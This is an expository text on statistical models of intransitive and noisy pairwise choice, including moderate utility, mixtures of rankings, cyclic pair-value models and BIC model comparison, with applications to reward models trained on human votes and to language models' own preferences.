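The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit some patterns of hesitation. For example, a child may hesitate between a bicycle and a pony, immediately prefer a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, to the first, and still hesitate between the second bicycle and the pony. If the child is equally likely to choose the first bicycle or the pony, the model gives them equal utility. It therefore predicts that the child will choose the second bicycle over the pony as often as over the first bicycle.

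*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, analyses a model that divides each utility difference by a distance d(A,B), which is larger for options that are harder to compare. The distances must behave like distances on a map, so d(A,C) cannot exceed d(A,B) + d(B,C). They prove that the model fits a set of choice proportions exactly when the proportions satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, which means that if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least ½, then P(A,C) must be higher than the smaller of the two, unless all three are equal.

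The model implies this condition because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, while the distance between them is at most the sum of the other two distances. The ratio for A and C therefore cannot be lower than both other ratios.

In a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo, prison inmates judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. The same difference in size explains both figures if the distance between the rectangles is about two and a half times as large when their shapes differ. Gambles can produce the same pattern. In another experiment, 21 students chose one gamble 95% of the time over a second that was worse in every respect, but only 78% of the time over a third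 that was about as attractive as the second.

A moderate utility model can also correct a ranking that the Bradley–Terry model gets wrong. The respondent who found A unusual chose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model ranked B first, but a moderate utility model can rank A first and come within one percentage point of all three proportions.

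One utility function with uniform error cannot fit either of Jim's two advisers. The first has a majority cycle, and the second chooses A over C only 70% of the time, compared with 90% for his preferred option in each of the other two pairs. The analyst could fit the second adviser by giving every pair its own precision and dropping the rule that a larger difference in utility makes choices more consistent. But Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that any utilities in the right order then fit equally well, so the analyst can learn only the ranking from the data. Xing interprets precision as attention, so a 60% share may mean that two options are nearly equal or that the respondent overlooked an important difference between them.

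More repetitions do not solve this problem because, even with the rule about distances, three options leave five unknowns (two utility gaps and three distances) to estimate from only three proportions. The analyst needs other information, such as which options share attributes. The nested logit model uses this information by setting one distance for options in the same group and a larger one for options in different groups.

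Moderate utility still makes useful predictions. If a respondent's majority choices rank three options, her three choice proportions can come in six orders from largest to smallest, and the model allows four of them. With five options, it allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders possible under weak stochastic transitivity.

### Several utility functions for one person

The second alternative adds noise to each ranking in the mixture, so it can describe someone who both changes her mind and makes mistakes. The weight on each utility function is the share of occasions on which she uses it.

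A mixture of three utility functions fits Jim's first adviser perfectly, which is unsurprising because it has six utility gaps and two free weights, with only three choice proportions to fit. Proportions alone may not distinguish this mixture model from moderate utility. If P(A,C) is at least as large as the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C), then P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) cannot exceed the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C), which is at most 1. Moderately transitive proportions therefore always meet the triangle inequalities, and with up to five options some mixture of rankings always reproduces them.

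The analyst needs to know which answers reflect the same ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of respondent requires rankings of three or more options, not just choices between pairs. An individual's answers to a round of questions can serve as a ranking if her preferences stay the same throughout the round. If Jim had asked his adviser about all three pairs at every meeting, he would have seen her three rankings directly.

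Long lists of options also help, but only because the model makes stronger assumptions about them. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, while each Bradley–Terry utility function has only 49 free values, so an analyst can estimate several functions from the choice proportions if each one has the Bradley–Terry form.

A mixture is not always a natural explanation for a majority cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) found that only about 6% of random weightings of the six rankings of three options produced a majority cycle. The adviser's combination of three equally weighted rankings is unusual.

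To predict a respondent's next answer, the analyst also has to guess which utility function she will use. The model is better if it includes any observable variable, such as the day of the week, that predicts which one she will use.

### Utility that depends on the question

When wording or layout affects the answers, the analyst can fit a separate utility function for each version of the question. With two versions, this doubles the number of utilities to estimate, so it helps to assume that changing the version has the same effect on every pair.

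Suppose a respondent chooses A over B 80% of the time when A appears second and 60% when it appears first. Her log-odds of choosing A are 1.39 and 0.41. If position has the same effect on both options, the utility gap between A and B is the average of these, 0.90, and appearing second adds 0.49 to the log-odds. Without a position effect, she would choose A 71% of the time.

The average across positions is a sensible neutral point, but there is no such point between a question about lives saved and one about deaths. The model can therefore estimate how much the wording matters, but it cannot show which answers to trust or predict the respondent's answers to a third wording.

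The survey must show the same pairs in different versions. Xing proves that, if every pair can have its own unexplained shift, some set of shifts will reproduce the data for any utilities. The analyst also can't detect some effects by checking the model's fit. If respondents like flats with photographs, and flat A is the only one that always has a photograph, the Bradley–Terry model includes the appeal of the photograph in A's utility and fits perfectly.

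The same approach works for lists. The analyst can estimate how much the decoy D adds to C's utility, but she cannot assume that another decoy would add the same amount.

### A value for each pair

The last alternative replaces the utility of each option with a strength of preference v(A,B) for each pair, where v(B,A) = −v(A,B). The economist Wayne Shafer introduced it in 1974. A respondent prefers A to B if v(A,B) is positive. Preferences can form a cycle because v(A,B), v(B,C) and v(C,A) can all be positive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add noise to each value. Ordinary utility is the special case v(A,B) = u(A) − u(B), while regret theory and Tversky's additive difference model use other formulas for v.

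With no formula for v, the model reproduces any set of proportions but cannot predict a choice between two options that the respondent has never compared. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* offers a compromise:

v(A,B) = s(A) − s(B) + c(A,B),

where s is an ordinary score and c contains only the cyclic part. With three options, c is a single number that applies to each step around the circle. For Jim's second adviser, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 2.20, 2.20 and −0.85. Scores cancel around a circle, so c is a third of the sum, or 1.18. The remaining steps are 1.01 each, so he has a clear ranking and a substantial cyclic tendency.

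Because three numbers will always fit three proportions, the model assumes that most cyclic terms are close to zero. It pulls weak terms towards zero and leaves strong ones almost unchanged. It can also attribute part of a cycle to recorded features of the pairs, such as their wording. Recovering all the cyclic terms directly requires answers about every pair, and the model's predictions about missing pairs are extrapolation.

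Another solution is to give each option a position instead of a score. In the simplest version of the model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), options are points on a circle, and v(A,B) is proportional to the sine of the angle from A to B. Three options 120 degrees apart then form a perfect cycle. If the constant of proportionality is 0.8, the respondent chooses each option over the next two thirds of the time, as Jim's first adviser does. The model can predict choices from new pairs because it estimates a position for each option. But each option beats only those less than half a circle ahead of it, so no fourth option can beat all three options in the cycle.

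### Choosing between the models

A more flexible model always fits the existing answers at least as well as a simpler model that is a special case of it, so the analyst should test it on answers she left out of the fit. She should choose which answers to leave out based on what she wants to predict. Omitting some repetitions tests predictions for familiar questions, omitting whole pairs tests predictions for new comparisons, and omitting the final session tests whether the preferences persist. A model with a free value for every pair may predict repeated questions well, but it gives no prediction for pairs left out of the fit.

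If there are too few answers to set any aside, the analyst can penalize flexibility directly. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of answers and L is the likelihood. Lower values are better. For Jim's first adviser, adding a cyclic term to the Bradley–Terry model removes a misfit of 10.2 at a cost of ln 90 = 4.5, so the cyclic model wins. If she had given only six answers per pair in the same proportions, the misfit would be 2.0 and the cost 2.9. The Bradley–Terry model would then win, although it would be just as wrong about her.

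The cyclic model's better score does not show that she has a cyclic preference. A mixture of her three daily rankings fits equally well with two free weights instead of three parameters, so its BIC is even lower. This comparison overstates the mixture's advantage, however, because the analyst has already picked the right three rankings out of six.

Correctly predicting new answers does not prove that a respondent's preferences are non-transitive. A pair-value model would correctly predict every answer from a respondent whose cycle arose only because some questions described lives saved and others described deaths.

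To show that a preference is cyclic, the analyst needs another kind of evidence, such as a change of wording, repeated questions within a session or response times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times, calling a pair fast if a person's average response time for it was below her median for all pairs. If speed were unrelated to cycles, at most about one cycle in eight would consist entirely of fast pairs. The actual share was 54% in Davis-Stober's experiment and 90% in Kalenscher's. This is evidence against noise as the main cause, although quick decision rules could also explain it.

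### Human votes on AI answers

Developers of AI chatbots face the same choice of model when they learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers use the results to train a reward model, a program that scores each answer. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, so the score is a utility function for a whole group of people.

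Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations without real cycles (p = 0.008), so the excess is probably real but small. After allowing for chance, the best single set of scores lost about 0.0013 bits per vote (one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss). For Jim's first adviser, the loss is 0.082 bits, about 60 times as much.

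*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) names three early models in Chatbot Arena data whose results violate weak stochastic transitivity. This does not show that any voter had a cyclic preference, because the votes came from many people and many different questions, and pooling them may have created the cycle.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when majority votes form a cycle, the scores depend on which pairs people happened to compare. Jim's scores, for example, would have changed if he had offered one pair more often. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation and corrects or gives less weight to cyclic judgements that conflict with answers people have checked. This is reasonable if those judgements are mistakes, but it could remove the consistent preferences of a minority.

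Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, instead added a cyclic part, using the position model from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* alongside an ordinary score. The score solves the problem of the fourth option, because an option with a high enough score can beat a whole cycle. They tested the combination on RewardBench 2, where a reward model mostly has to pick the best of four answers:

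| Reward model | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Positions only (best version) | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Score plus positions (best version) | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The gains are modest and may have little to do with cycles, because the benchmark tests whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones, which a single score can do. Small design changes to the combined model also shifted its average by up to 1.1 points, sometimes upwards. In a separate test the model learned cyclic preferences, but Huang and colleagues had constructed those cycles from ratings of several qualities. There is still little evidence that cycles in real human feedback are large enough to justify a pair-value model.

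### Choices made by language models

Researchers also fit these utility models to language models' choices. The results don't describe people, but they illustrate how much the conclusions depend on pooling.

Two studies seem to disagree about mixtures of utility functions. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to choose repeatedly from pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and potential accident victims. Almost all the results violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than independent, identically distributed noise could explain. In most cases, a mixture of up to five noisy Bradley–Terry functions predicted pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single function did.

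This does not rule out a single ranking, because noise that varies by pair also violates strong stochastic transitivity. Several orderings also do not necessarily mean several sets of values. For one model, two of the estimated orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked Denver as the third-largest American city on the list, while the ordering with the most weight ranked it 41st. A city's size is a matter of fact, so these orderings reflect confusion about Denver rather than different values.

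Chawla and colleagues also fitted weighted orderings to existing human answers about accident victims. One ordering, with a weight of 59%, gave priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, gave priority to high-status people such as doctors and executives. Because the answers were pooled across respondents, the two orderings may belong to different people.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness and loyalty. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking in the weak sense, but only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings without errors.

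Wasson and colleagues regard this as weak evidence of structure, but 36 is far more than chance would produce, since answers chosen by coin toss about seven options would fit a ranking only once in about 400 sets. The stronger reason for doubt is that reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or how the answers violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. This may help explain the apparent disagreement with Chawla and colleagues, whose mixture did not account for wording or presentation order. They still found violations of strong stochastic transitivity when they held both constant, but some of their estimated orderings could be reactions to the way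 they asked the question. Their mixture also allowed for errors, which makes it much easier to fit.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that 12 language models' choices between investments were almost perfectly transitive. But changing an option's position or adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Utilities that depend on the question would fit these choices better than a cyclic term.

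### Recommending an option without a single ranking

Choice probabilities are enough for prediction, but recommending an option also requires judging what is better for the respondent. The analyst can still recommend the top-ranked option if only the noise varies by pair, but if the respondent has several utility functions, the best option depends on which one applies.

A respondent whose choices form a settled cycle may have no top option but still prefer a group of options to the rest. Suppose her choices among A, B and C form a cycle, but she prefers all three to D. The Bradley–Terry model with a cyclic term can then place A, B and C in a first block and D in a second, so the analyst can reject D without ranking the other three. The model puts options in separate blocks only when the evidence supports every preference between the blocks.

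The analyst could use a lottery to choose within the top group. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes maximal lotteries, a method for groups whose majority votes form a cycle. The probabilities are set so that no single option would beat the lottery on average. If a majority prefers A to B by 60% to 40%, B to C by 70% to 30%, and C to A by 80% to 20%, the probabilities are 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. When one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. This is a fair way to settle a disagreement between voters, but it is less convincing for one person whose preferences consistently form a cycle, because she would want to exchange whichever option she received.

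The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009. It counts A as better than B only if the respondent never chooses B when A is available. Suppose she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, but picks A from the full list. By this rule, A is better than B and B is better than C, but C is not better than A, because she chose A when C was available. The cycle disappears, and A is the only option that nothing else beats. One extra question about the full list is therefore worth asking, although context effects may influence the answer.

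The rule often leaves more than one option to choose from. For the respondent whose ranking of the three disease programmes reversed with the wording, no programme is better than another in both versions. Bernheim and Rangel would let the analyst discard answers that came from a misunderstanding, but someone has to show that there was one. Noise is also a problem, because a single slip can break a rule that depends on "never". With repeated answers, the analyst has to replace "never" with a threshold, such as less than 10% of the time, and check whether the recommendation changes when the threshold does.
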